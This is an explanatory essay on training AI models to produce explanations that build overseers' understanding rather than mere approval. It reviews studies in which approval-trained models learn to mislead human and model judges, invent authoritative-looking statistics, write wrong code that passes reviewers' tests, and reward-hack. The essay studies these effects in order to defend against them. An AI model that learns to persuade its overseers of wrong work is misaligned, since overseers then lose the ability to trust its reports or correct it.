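# Training AI models to explain so that overseers understand rather than merely agree

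## Agreeing, checking and understanding

Large language models explain much of their own work. A model that repairs a program, for example, usually adds a note on what was wrong and why the repair works. The overseer, who is a person or a weaker model standing in for one, must judge the work and may read little besides the note. The note can help the overseer judge this repair and others like it, or just make the overseer more willing to approve. Researchers who train models to explain want to reward better judgment, but data on approval is far easier to collect.

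The problem is part of scalable oversight, a branch of AI safety research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites two standard definitions of the field's task. Dario Amodei and colleagues described it in 2016 as making effective use of limited human oversight when training AI models. Samuel Bowman and colleagues described it in 2022 as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

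### Why overseers rely on the model's account

Some work is beyond the overseer's expertise, which *LLM Wardens* (2026) calls a capability asymmetry, but more of it is beyond what the overseer has time to check. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, an essay from an online forum, argues that time is the more central difficulty, because people could eventually understand almost any single action of an AI system if they investigated it long enough, but they have many actions to oversee and little time for each. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes both situations for agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own.

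The pressure is clearest in software. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and Bodkin and colleagues argue that this volume threatens to overwhelm human oversight well before AI produces work that experts could not follow. A software architect interviewed for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (Stolze and Strässle, 2026) said that reviewing a model's code by hand takes three to four times as long as generating it. An overseer in that position reads the model's summary and either samples the code or skips it. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who barely looks at raw code anymore and sees colleagues depending on models "even to perceive the world". They also cite Anthropic's report that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work. On the scale Anthropic used, a person still supervises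 and approves work that AI leads, but the definition does not require that person to understand it.

### How approval training works

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its parameters, billions of adjustable numbers, determine how probable each next token is. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks many times. A scoring procedure gives each attempt a number, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable. For code, the scoring procedure can be a program that runs tests. No such program exists for essays, advice or explanations, so developers rely on people's judgments.

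Approval training means training a model on ratings of its outputs by people, or by a model that imitates them. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People read two answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. Engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. In the usual formulation it gives each answer a score r, and the predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

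1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores give even odds, and a lead of two points gives A about an 88% chance of being preferred. Developers then train the original model by reinforcement learning, with r as the reward. They usually subtract from r a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point, because the reward model's scores are reliable only for text similar to what people rated.

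The rater judges each explanation as soon as they read it. Two explanations that please the rater equally earn the same reward, even if one taught the rater something and the other only sounded right. Nobody tests the rater later on a different problem to see what they can now do. Experiments have shown that models trained this way can learn to convince raters of wrong answers.

### A reviewer reads about a bug

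Suppose an online shop sometimes charges a customer twice for one order. The shop's program sends a payment request to a payment company and, if no reply arrives within five seconds, sends it again. Each request carries an identifier, and the payment company ignores any request with an identifier it has already received. A developer asks a model to find the fault. The model reports that the program creates a new identifier for every attempt, so the payment company treats a retry as a new payment. The model then moves one line of code so that all attempts at the same payment share an identifier. A reviewer must accept or reject the change.

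The reviewer may simply agree, because the note is fluent, the fault is familiar, and thirty more changes are waiting. Persuasion is a rise in acceptance of the model's claim, whether or not the claim is true. In that case, the same reviewer would have approved an equally fluent note in which the model blamed a collision between two orders in the database and added a lock to prevent it.

A more careful reviewer uses the note to check the case. The note identifies the line to look at and suggests a test, which is to hold back the payment company's reply for six seconds and count the charges. The old code produces two charges and the new code produces one. If the model had added the database lock instead, the test would still have produced two, and the reviewer would have rejected the change. This check requires less of the reviewer than finding the fault would have. In the discussion under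 *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, overseers must be able to tell how good the model's answer is, even if they do not know the best one.

For an overseer, understanding means judging new cases more accurately without the model's help. For example, a reviewer who understood the original repair might see a refund program a month later that sometimes pays out twice, and would first check where it creates identifiers. The reviewer could also see when the original repair would fail. If the payment program crashes between two attempts without having saved the identifier, it will create a new one on restarting and charge the customer again. The reviewer would also know that sharing an identifier among retries doesn't help when a customer presses the "pay" button twice, because that starts two separate payments.

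Agreeing, checking and understanding do not always occur together. The delayed-reply test works even for a reviewer who doesn't know what an identifier is for. Similarly, Avigad (2026) observes in *Mathematical Understanding* that mathematicians often feel they have verified a proof line by line without fully understanding it, and quotes Henri Poincaré's remark that most readers also want to know why the steps follow one another in that order and no other. A reviewer may also learn a good deal about retries from a note but be unable to check the change because it runs to four hundred files and nobody has a day to read them. Understanding can even lower agreement. A reviewer who has learned from the note how identifiers work may notice that the model did not account for crashes, and so reject the change.

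Researchers and engineers disagree about how much an overseer needs to understand. Bodkin and colleagues call approval without comprehension meaningless. They propose audits in which the people responsible for a piece of AI research explain it to independent auditors, without AI assistance, and must stop work on it if they cannot. They would require deep understanding of a system's design and behaviour and familiarity with its results, but only a limited understanding of why a neural network does what it does, since nobody in the industry has more. The engineers whom Stolze and Strässle interviewed said the understanding required depends on the stakes. One thought that a short-lived prototype may need no line-by-line understanding, but that moving a live database requires someone to understand every statement.

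"Meaningless" seems too strong for a small change that has passed a good test, but a lack of understanding causes problems later. One of the engineers described code that was "functionally correct, but nobody understands why", and another could no longer change parts of a system, not knowing why they were there.

### Explaining the task and explaining the model

The note about identifiers explains a task, in this case why the shop charges twice and why the repair stops it. The reviewer might also ask why the model chose this repair. If the model replies that it traced the duplicate requests through the shop's logs, it is explaining its own behaviour. That reply can be false even if the repair is right, since the model may have tried one edit after another until the tests passed. The model may also have traced the requests as it said and still chosen a wrong repair. An explanation of behaviour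 is faithful if it reports what caused the behaviour.

Models sometimes find ways to score well without doing what their developers intended, which researchers call reward hacking. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that agents can reach the right outputs for the wrong reasons in this way. Reviewers therefore need to look at how an agent worked as well as what it produced.

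People's explanations of their own decisions raise the same difficulty. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) gives the example of an official who denies a disability claim. Nobody can verify that the written reasons match the thinking that led to the denial, so the law holds officials to account for what they say they did. AI systems differ in that researchers can inspect their internal computations directly, though so far with partial success.

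How to test whether a reader has understood an explanation depends on what it explains. A reader who understands an explanation of a task can judge new problems of that type, while one who understands an explanation of a model's behaviour can predict what the model will do when the input changes, such as whether it would still have moved that line if the logs had been missing.

### Michie's three grades of machine learning

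In 1988 Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, set out three criteria for machine learning. The weak criterion requires a system's predictions to improve as it receives more data. The strong criterion also requires the system to express what it has learned in symbols, such as logical rules, that a person could in principle read. The ultra-strong criterion adds that the system must teach its hypothesis to a person, who must then perform better than someone who has studied only the same data.

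That comparison is necessary because people can learn from examples without any help. A good score after reading the machine's rules proves little unless we compare it with the score of people who had only the examples. The strong criterion concerns only the text, so a machine can meet it by printing a correct rule that no one can use.

In *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, a report for the US Army Research Institute, Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) worked on the chess endgame of king and two bishops against king and queen, which has some hundred million positions. A computer can work through all of them and store the results in a database. The database shows definitively whether a position is won and what the best move is, but it gives no reason that a player could apply to the next position. The report's long-term aim was software that could tutor human experts in subjects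 too complex for them to master unaided. It also warned that automating functions such as air-traffic control would be dangerous without knowledge in a form that both computers and people could use.

Later definitions of machine learning mostly kept predictive accuracy and dropped comprehensibility, which was harder to measure. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, are among those who have revived Michie's highest grade. They require that explanations measurably improve people's performance on unseen cases, compared with learning alone. Michie's criterion is whether the pupil becomes better at the task, but an overseer must also notice when the teacher is wrong.

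### Understanding as an ability

Many philosophers would accept Michie's choice of evidence. On one influential view, to understand something is to be able to do certain things with what one knows. The philosopher Alison Hills gives a list, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* sets out. Let p be a fact (the shop charges twice) and q the reason for it (each retry carries a new identifier). Let p′ and q′ be a similar fact and its reason, as with the refund program. Someone who understands why p can

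- follow another person's explanation of why p;
- explain it in their own words;
- conclude p, or probably p, from q;
- conclude p′, or probably p′, from q′;
- give q as the reason when told p;
- give q′ as the reason when told p′.

The two abilities that involve p′ and q′ are the ones that carry over to new cases, and a reviewer who has only agreed with the note may have neither. Hills allows that people have these abilities to different degrees and that some cases may require further ones.

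The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of mechanics who understand engines and can therefore make sense of an engine they have never seen and anticipate how changing one part will affect the others. Avigad similarly says that a teacher who is asked what it means for a student to understand complex analysis will describe the problems the student can solve.

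Some philosophers dispute that abilities set understanding apart from ordinary knowledge. Emily Sullivan argues that knowledge takes abilities too, since knowing that a traffic light is red involves being able to register a change. Christoph Kelp imagines an all-knowing being who never draws an inference yet seems to understand everything. Stuart, in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, proposes replacing abilities with skills, because skills are specific to a task and people can learn them. The dispute matters less for oversight than for philosophy, because a reviewer has to draw conclusions as well as know things.

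Henk de Regt distinguishes the feeling of understanding from understanding itself, and holds that a person can have either without the other. Stephen Grimm uses "subjective understanding" for a grasp of how claims fit together that does not depend on their being true. A reviewer could grasp how the claims in the false note about colliding orders fit together and feel that they understood what happened. A rating collected at that moment would reflect this feeling rather than understanding itself.

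Philosophers also disagree about whether one person can give another understanding by telling them something. Hills doubts it because abilities in general are hard to pass on in words. Grimm replies that when someone late for a meeting says "traffic", the listener understands why they are late. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this reply, telling works when the listener already has the right concepts. For example, a reviewer who knows what a retry is can learn from two sentences what a newcomer would not learn from ten pages. Because an explanation's effect depends on its reader, training a model on that effect requires testing a reader.

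### Proxy readers

Researchers often use a proxy reader, a model that takes the place of a human reader during training. A training run can produce hundreds of thousands of explanations, and each would need a reader who had not yet learned the material. People can't unlearn a lesson before trying the next version of it, but researchers can restart a model from a saved copy each time. The proxy can act as a verifier, which judges whether a solution is correct; as a learner, which reads an explanation and then solves new problems; or as a simulator, which predicts what another model will do.

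The idea extends existing practice, since the reward model in approval training already stands in for people, though only for their preferences. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) observes that organisations increasingly let AI check AI. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* describes a proposal called recursive reward modelling, in which developers stack such learned evaluators in layers ultimately based on human judgment.

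A proxy reader is useful only to the extent that it resembles the people it replaces. It may already know how retries and identifiers work, in which case we can't judge the note by how well the proxy does after reading it. It may also understand a dense page that a tired reviewer would not, or miss an error that the reviewer would catch. Ai and colleagues had language models score explanations, but treated those scores as supporting evidence and kept the human trial as the test.

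## Why training for approval produces persuasive explanations

In approval training, a model receives a reward when a judge accepts its answer. The judge may be a person, a reward model or another proxy reader. All judges make mistakes, and training tends to make these mistakes more frequent because the model gradually learns which wrong answers the judge accepts. An answer often comes with an explanation of the task, which gives the model more ways to make the answer convincing.

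### What the reward measures

Suppose the judge gives each answer a reward of 1 for acceptance or 0 for rejection. Let a be the model's accuracy, meaning the share of its answers that are correct. Let t be the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, known as the false positive rate. The model's average reward is

a × t + (1 − a) × f.

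A perfect judge accepts every correct answer and no wrong ones, so t is 1, f is 0 and the average reward is a. The model can then earn more only by being right more often. With an imperfect judge, it can also earn more by getting the judge to accept a larger share of its wrong answers, which raises f.

If a model earns a reward of 1 for each answer a judge accepts, it can gain more by becoming persuasive than by becoming accurate. For example, a model that answers 20% of questions correctly earns an average reward of 0.66 from a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones. Raising its accuracy to 30% would increase the reward to 0.69. Keeping its accuracy at 20% but making its wrong answers more convincing, so that the judge accepts 70% of them, would increase it to 0.74. If the judge cannot tell right from wrong, accuracy has no effect on the reward, which depends only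 on how often the judge accepts answers.

Accuracy may also be harder to improve. The training algorithm can only reinforce attempts that the model makes, and on a problem beyond the model's ability every attempt is wrong, though the judge still accepts some. For example, a model that cannot find why an online shop charges customers twice might write ten notes, all giving the wrong cause, and the judge might approve the three that describe a believable collision in the database. Training then makes the model more likely to write notes like those three, even if nobody intends that result and the model has no wish to deceive.

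### Human judges with a few minutes each

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary approval training has this effect on people. Most earlier experiments induced misleading behaviour on purpose, for example by instructing a model to deceive. Wen and colleagues used common training methods and gave no such instruction.

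In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it in one run against a reward model that imitated people's judgments of such arguments, and in another against a general reward model built from votes on ChatbotArena, a website where users compare chatbots' replies. In the programming task, a model wrote solutions to algorithmic problems. A solution counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's unit tests, which run a program on set inputs and check its output. A pilot study had shown that people mostly check such programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests.

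The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which were which. The readers had three minutes for each question, while the students had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | False positive rate |
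|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The 58.5% error rate is worse than guessing, since each question had two answers. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so the judges had not become careless. When Wen and colleagues trained on correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

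The trained reading model invented statistics that judges found authoritative and picked out passages that seemed to support the wrong answer. The untrained model also invented evidence, but that evidence was often irrelevant, and the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. These flaws had helped readers notice errors, and training removed them.

In programming, the trained model's wrong programs often passed every test the students wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3%, but only the untrained model's program failed the student's first test. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so students relied more on testing. A check like the delayed-reply test in the shop example is therefore less reliable if training has rewarded the model for passing such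 checks.

The models had only about seven billion parameters, and judges with more time might have caught more errors. But overseers are often short of time too, so the time limits were fairly realistic.

### Model judges and the limit on the gap

Developers often replace human judges with models, many of which judge without access to correct answers. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) studied what happens when a model trains on its own verdicts. A four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote several answers to each school mathematics problem and judged them itself. Zhou then trained it to favour the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected, and used the correct answers only to measure the results. The model had to answer in a short format that prevented long reasoning and kept its accuracy low.

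After two rounds of training, the judge accepted 93.8% of answers, up from 71.6%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou used the same algorithm and data but rewarded correct answers instead, the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and accuracy did not widen, and accuracy rose by three percentage points. The wrong answers that fooled the judge after training were shorter on average than those that fooled it before, so the model had not simply learned to pad its answers. They were neatly laid out but contained faulty arithmetic.

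Zhou also derives a ceiling on how far a judge can overestimate a model. Subtracting accuracy from the average reward gives the gap between the judge's verdicts and the truth:

gap = (1 − a) × f − a × (1 − t).

The second term cannot be negative and f cannot exceed 1, so the gap is at most 1 − a, the share of answers that are wrong. This limit follows from arithmetic and holds for any judge, because a judge can overcount correct answers only by accepting wrong ones. In the experiment, training came close to the limit. The gap reached 73.5 percentage points, and the starting accuracy allowed at most 79.1.

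On a related set of problems, where the model could reason step by step and began at 83.6% accuracy, the gap was only 8.6 points, but the judge accepted 54% of the remaining wrong answers. The gap can therefore be small because the model makes few errors, even if the judge misses many of them. It can grow most on tasks near the limit of the model's ability, where overseers most need a reliable judge.

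Training does not always produce this effect. When Zhou repeated the training with one of Google's Gemma models, the judge's acceptance rate rose without any gain in accuracy in three of five runs. Selection can also produce the effect without any training. Zhou took 16 attempts at each programming problem and kept one that the judge accepted. The gap between acceptance and accuracy rose from 20 to 59 points, while the share of chosen programs that worked hardly changed.

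### Why more judges did not help, and what did

In Zhou's experiments, adding judges did not solve the problem, even though different models should make different mistakes. Zhou showed the trained model's wrong answers to a panel of three models from different developers and counted an answer as accepted only if all three accepted it. The panel accepted 55% of them, up from 44% before training. A Qwen3 model more than three times the size of the original judge accepted 77%. Training against the panel's verdict raised the panel's acceptance of wrong answers to 73%.

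Zhou's explanation is that all these judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. If an answer looks plausible enough to convince every judge, no voting rule will reject it unless the rule counts approval against an answer. Independent errors would partly cancel out, but the judges' errors were correlated.

The judge accepted far fewer wrong answers when it had to commit to its own answer first. When it was only told to recompute the answer and reject it when uncertain, it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before making any comparison, it accepted 1.2%, even with the other answer still in view. Zhou concludes that the judge had been anchoring on the answer it saw. If the judge's own answer is independent, it accepts a wrong answer only when it has made the same mistake, so f cannot exceed its own error rate. This judge solved about 93% of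 the problems, so the limit is about 7%.

The remedy also worked as a training reward. Zhou had the judge solve each problem without seeing the model's answer, then accept the model's answer only if it matched the judge's own. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The model did not become more accurate, but the judge no longer overestimated its accuracy.

The method requires a judge that can solve the task. On the programming problems, committing to an answer first helped a judge with eight billion parameters but slightly harmed one with 1.7 billion, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The method also requires answers that can be checked for an exact match, which rules out essays and most explanations.

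An overseer who lacks the expertise to solve a problem cannot use the remedy, and one who is only short of time would have to spend that time solving the problem. A partial version may still be useful. For example, a reviewer could write down where they expect the fault to be before reading the model's note about the double charges.

### The effect of the explanation itself

Training changes answers and explanations together, so it is hard to tell how much the explanations contribute. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the answers fixed and varied only the explanations. Fourteen models that process both images and text judged answers to questions about medical images, charts and other pictures. Each answer came with no explanation, a plain justification, the step-by-step reasoning that produced it, or an argument written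 with one of 41 persuasion techniques.

Without explanations, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers on average. They rejected 29.7% with plain justifications, 28.6% with step-by-step reasoning and 29.9% with deliberate persuasion. They also rejected fewer correct answers. An explanation might in principle help a judge distinguish right from wrong, or just make the judge readier to accept. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates the two effects. With t and f as before, and z the function that converts a proportion into its position on a standard bell curve,

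discriminability = z(t) − z(f)

criterion = −½ × (z(t) + z(f)).

Discriminability measures how well judges separate correct answers from wrong ones, and the criterion measures how much they demand before accepting an answer. All the types of explanation made judges more willing to accept answers, lowering the criterion by 0.39 to 0.45 on average, but none clearly changed average discriminability.

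In the main set of questions, 84 answers were correct and 96 were wrong. At the average rates Cai and colleagues measured, adding a plain justification to every answer would raise the average reward under the approval-training formula from about 0.67 to 0.78 without changing any answer. A developer who looked only at the judges' overall accuracy would hardly notice the effect. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points because the judges accepted more wrong answers but also more correct ones, and the two changes nearly cancelled out.

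The amount of rhetoric in a persuasion technique did not predict how much it lowered the rejection of wrong answers. Three models rated each explanation's persuasive rhetoric from 1 to 5. Plain justifications averaged about 1.5, and the persuasion techniques averaged between 1.8 and 3.0. Across the 41 techniques, the correlation between this rating and the fall in rejections was zero. Making threats, the technique with the most rhetoric, lowered rejections by 15.2 points, while packing in information, the technique with the least, lowered them by 14.4. None of the ratings were near the top of the scale, so the result may not hold for extreme rhetoric.

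The content of the explanation did affect judges' decisions. Generic text that didn't specifically support the answer made them slightly less willing to accept it, and an explanation borrowed from a different question made them much less willing. In a further test, judges had to identify objects in pictures. They rejected 73.0% of wrong answers without an explanation and 57.5% with a plain one. When the researchers also drew a red box around the object that the wrong answer named, judges rejected 50.3%. The box should have made the claim easier to check, but judges seem to have treated it mainly as further support for the answer.

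Asking judges to answer the question themselves first helped much less than in Zhou's experiment, raising their rejection of wrong answers by 13% relative to explanations alone. Zhou's limit suggests one reason, since these judges could answer only about half of the questions correctly. But even on easier questions, which they answered with 93% accuracy when asked directly, persuasive arguments lowered their rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

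Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. Explanations made Luna better at telling right answers from wrong ones, although they misled it on the object-identification pictures.

### How people respond to many claims

Information also seems to matter more than tone when AI systems try to persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of them, AI systems and people argued for positions on British policy, and the researchers measured how far each conversation moved the listener on a 100-point scale. The AI systems moved listeners 6.0 points more than champion debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

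The AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. In a follow-up, the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, and let debaters practise with a coaching tool. The restricted AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted one, and the coached debaters were 4.1 points less persuasive, so the restricted AI no longer had an advantage over them. The restriction also cut the AI's checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

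Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Listeners' sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false. False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot. This is a reason not to use raters' reports of how much an explanation taught them as a reward.

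The evidence about claims is partly correlational, because the restriction changed length, speed and the number of claims together. Policy positions also can't be marked right or wrong, so the experiments measured changes in attitude rather than mistakes. The experiments are relevant to oversight mainly because they show how little people discount false claims when reading quickly.

### Persuasion outside the laboratory

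Several writers doubt that such results carry over to ordinary life. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) provides the best evidence for their view, from a field experiment with 3,160 people. Some used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into such a conversation.

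In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) found little sign of AI persuasion in the American midterm elections of November 2026. One campaign had a chatbot text voters, and only 1.7% replied. Tadepalli argues that persuasion is easy in experiments because participants have agreed to pay attention, probably don't hold their views strongly, and treat the AI as a trusted source. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) likewise separates the ability to persuade from real influence, which may be harder to achieve. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 when they surveyed people again five to ten months later.

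These are good reasons for caution in applying the political results to elections, but an overseer's situation is much closer to the experiments. A reviewer reads the model's note as part of the job, has no long-held opinion about why the shop charges twice, and may well trust the model. The fading of the effect over time offers little protection, because the reviewer decides within minutes and the change then goes into use. Reviewers do have tests, colleagues and a reason to care about being right, which most survey participants lack. Experiments like that of Wen and colleagues, where people had a right answer to find and earned more for finding it, are therefore a better guide to the size of the effect in oversight.

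### Penalising tone and constraining content

Penalising emotive or boastful language during training could remove some manipulative explanations, but it would leave most of the problem in place. The plain justifications in the experiment by Cai and colleagues contained hardly any rhetoric and misled judges as much as deliberate persuasion did. The AI systems that out-argued the debaters used fewer words of emphasis and certainty than the human persuaders, and adjusting for such words did not reduce the AI's advantage. A model penalised for its tone could still earn reward for a calm, specific and false account, and training would favour such accounts.

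Constraining the content is more promising. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models discuss conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. Models that argued for a theory substantially raised belief in it, just as models that argued against one lowered it. Participants rated the models that promoted conspiracies as more informative than those that debunked them. Instructing the models to give only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting the theories.

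That instruction works only as far as the model knows what is accurate. It would not help if a model had misdiagnosed the double charges and sincerely reported the wrong cause. A model can also mislead by choosing which true statements to include, as the reading model did when it quoted real passages to support wrong answers. A reward that favours correct explanations therefore needs evidence of correctness besides the judge's impression, such as a known answer, a solution the judge has worked out independently, or tests the model could not anticipate. Researchers have also tried rewards that combine convincingness with correctness, and debates in which a second model argues against the first.

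## Testing whether a reader has understood

Researchers test explanations in four main ways. They ask readers how clear or helpful an explanation was, check whether readers judge the explained case correctly, count how often readers catch the model's errors, or take the explanation away and have readers judge new cases. For explanations of a model's behaviour, these new cases are changed inputs to the model. Each test is harder to pass by persuasion than the one before it, and usually costs more to run.

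### Ratings of clarity and helpfulness

Ratings are the easiest evidence to collect, but they measure how well reviewers feel they understand. Reviewers can be wrong about that, just as students can be wrong about how much they have learned.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared people's ratings with their judgments. The participants were high school graduates, who could follow an explanation of a problem from an Indian engineering entrance exam but mostly could not solve the problem themselves. Each person judged whether eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1 were right, of which four were, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. Five groups of 25 people saw the answers with different kinds of explanation or with none.

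Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes most often (83.0% of the time) for arguments that a different model had written afterwards to defend the answer, and least often (56.5%) for the reasoning that R1 had written before answering.

When people found R1's reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of its answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Some wrong answers may come with more convincing reasoning than others, so this comparison doesn't prove that finding the reasoning helpful made anyone a worse judge. But a developer who trained a model on these helpfulness ratings would mostly reward it for getting its answers accepted.

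### Accuracy on the explained case

Checking whether readers judge the explained case correctly gives better evidence of understanding, if researchers compare them with readers who saw the same answer without an explanation. Without that comparison, researchers would attribute the effect of seeing the answer to the explanation.

In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of an AI system's answer separately from the effect of its explanation. They gave 27 master's students visual puzzles, each a grid of nine panels with one missing. The students chose an answer alone, could change it after seeing the AI's answer, and could change it again after seeing the explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after the answer and 48.8% after the explanation, so the whole gain came from the answer. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed after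 the answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

The mix of right and wrong answers also matters. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Justified or Just Convincing?* that a reader who accepts everything from a model that is right 90% of the time will score 90%. They instead sort answers into four types, according to whether the answer is right and whether readers judge it correctly without an explanation. They then average readers' scores across the four types, so that the rare wrong answers count as much as the common right ones, and hard cases as much as easy ones.

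In a human trial by Zhu and colleagues, 19 undergraduates judged 83.6% of mathematical answers correctly without an explanation and 80.9% with one. The researchers also used models as readers to follow a small language model, Tulu, through its training. Readers who saw only the answers to school arithmetic problems missed some of the wrong ones. Readers who saw the explanation caught 71.7% of those missed errors before Tulu went through a stage of approval training and 60.2% afterward.

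In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) studied how the layout of an explanation affects people's ability to find errors. They had OpenAI's GPT-5 solve arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats, and kept 27 that it solved correctly in all six. They inserted one error into some of the solutions to nine of these problems. In this part of the study, each of 50 participants saw a single problem in all six formats and marked the step that contained an error or said there was none. Afterwards, they chose the format they liked best.

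| Format | Preferred overall | Sound solutions wrongly flagged | Errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| The most common result of several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |

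The most popular format was among the worst for finding errors, and plain reasoning was the best. More people chose the series of smaller problems as the best format for locating errors than chose any other. They were partly right, since they located nine in ten errors with it, but they also flagged sound solutions more often than with any other format.

The false-alarm rates for sound solutions are uncertain because they rest on few judgments. Each participant saw each format once in this task, so each format received at most 50 judgments, divided between sound and faulty solutions. If the division was about even, 7.7% and 20.8% represent about two and five false alarms. The gaps in locating errors are much larger and less likely to be due to chance. Participants also saw the same problem six times, so a sound version could reveal the error in a faulty one. The random order spread this advantage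 across the formats, but it may have raised all the scores. The experiment tested participants only on the explained problem, so it measured how well they could check a solution, not what they learned from it.

### Recovery from the model's errors

Overseers matter most when the model is wrong, and an average over all questions can hide how well they do in those cases, so some researchers report them separately. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) covers 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, of which it got 46 right and 76 wrong. Showing people the model's top two answers raised their accuracy well above the baseline on the questions it got right, but made no meaningful difference on those it got wrong.

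In a second puzzle experiment, Cohen and colleagues measured recovery, which they define as rejecting the AI's wrong answer and choosing the right one. They divided 100 students into five groups of 20. One group worked alone and one saw only the AI's answer. Each of the other three saw the answer plus a written explanation, a map of the image regions that had influenced it, or the AI's probability for each option. Everyone attempted ten hard puzzles, and the AI was right on six.

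Students who read explanations recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors, while those who saw probabilities recovered from 37.5%. But the explanation group accepted more of the AI's correct answers, 84.2% against 75.8%, so its overall accuracy was 57.0%, not far below the probability group's 60.5%. The group that saw only the AI's answer scored 53.5%.

The first version of the paper concluded that explanations substantially suppress people's ability to recover from errors. It reported highly significant differences in recovery between the groups, but gave the same test statistic as for overall accuracy, so one of the two figures was probably a mistake. Later in 2026, Cohen and colleagues released a revision titled *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. In it, the difference between 16.2% and 37.5% narrowly missed the usual .05 threshold for statistical significance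 (p = .055). They concluded instead that no single kind of support was consistently best.

A difference that narrowly misses the threshold is still some evidence, but it may mean that probabilities helped people recover rather than that explanations stopped them. The first experiment allows a more direct comparison because the same people answered before and after the explanation. On puzzles that the AI had got wrong, their accuracy was 33.7% both times. The explanations did not help people catch errors, but there is little sign that they did harm.

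Recovery is also a strict measure. Each puzzle had eight options, and a student who noticed the AI's mistake but picked another wrong answer counted as not recovering. Students working alone solved only 24.6% of the puzzles, which limited how often students could recover.

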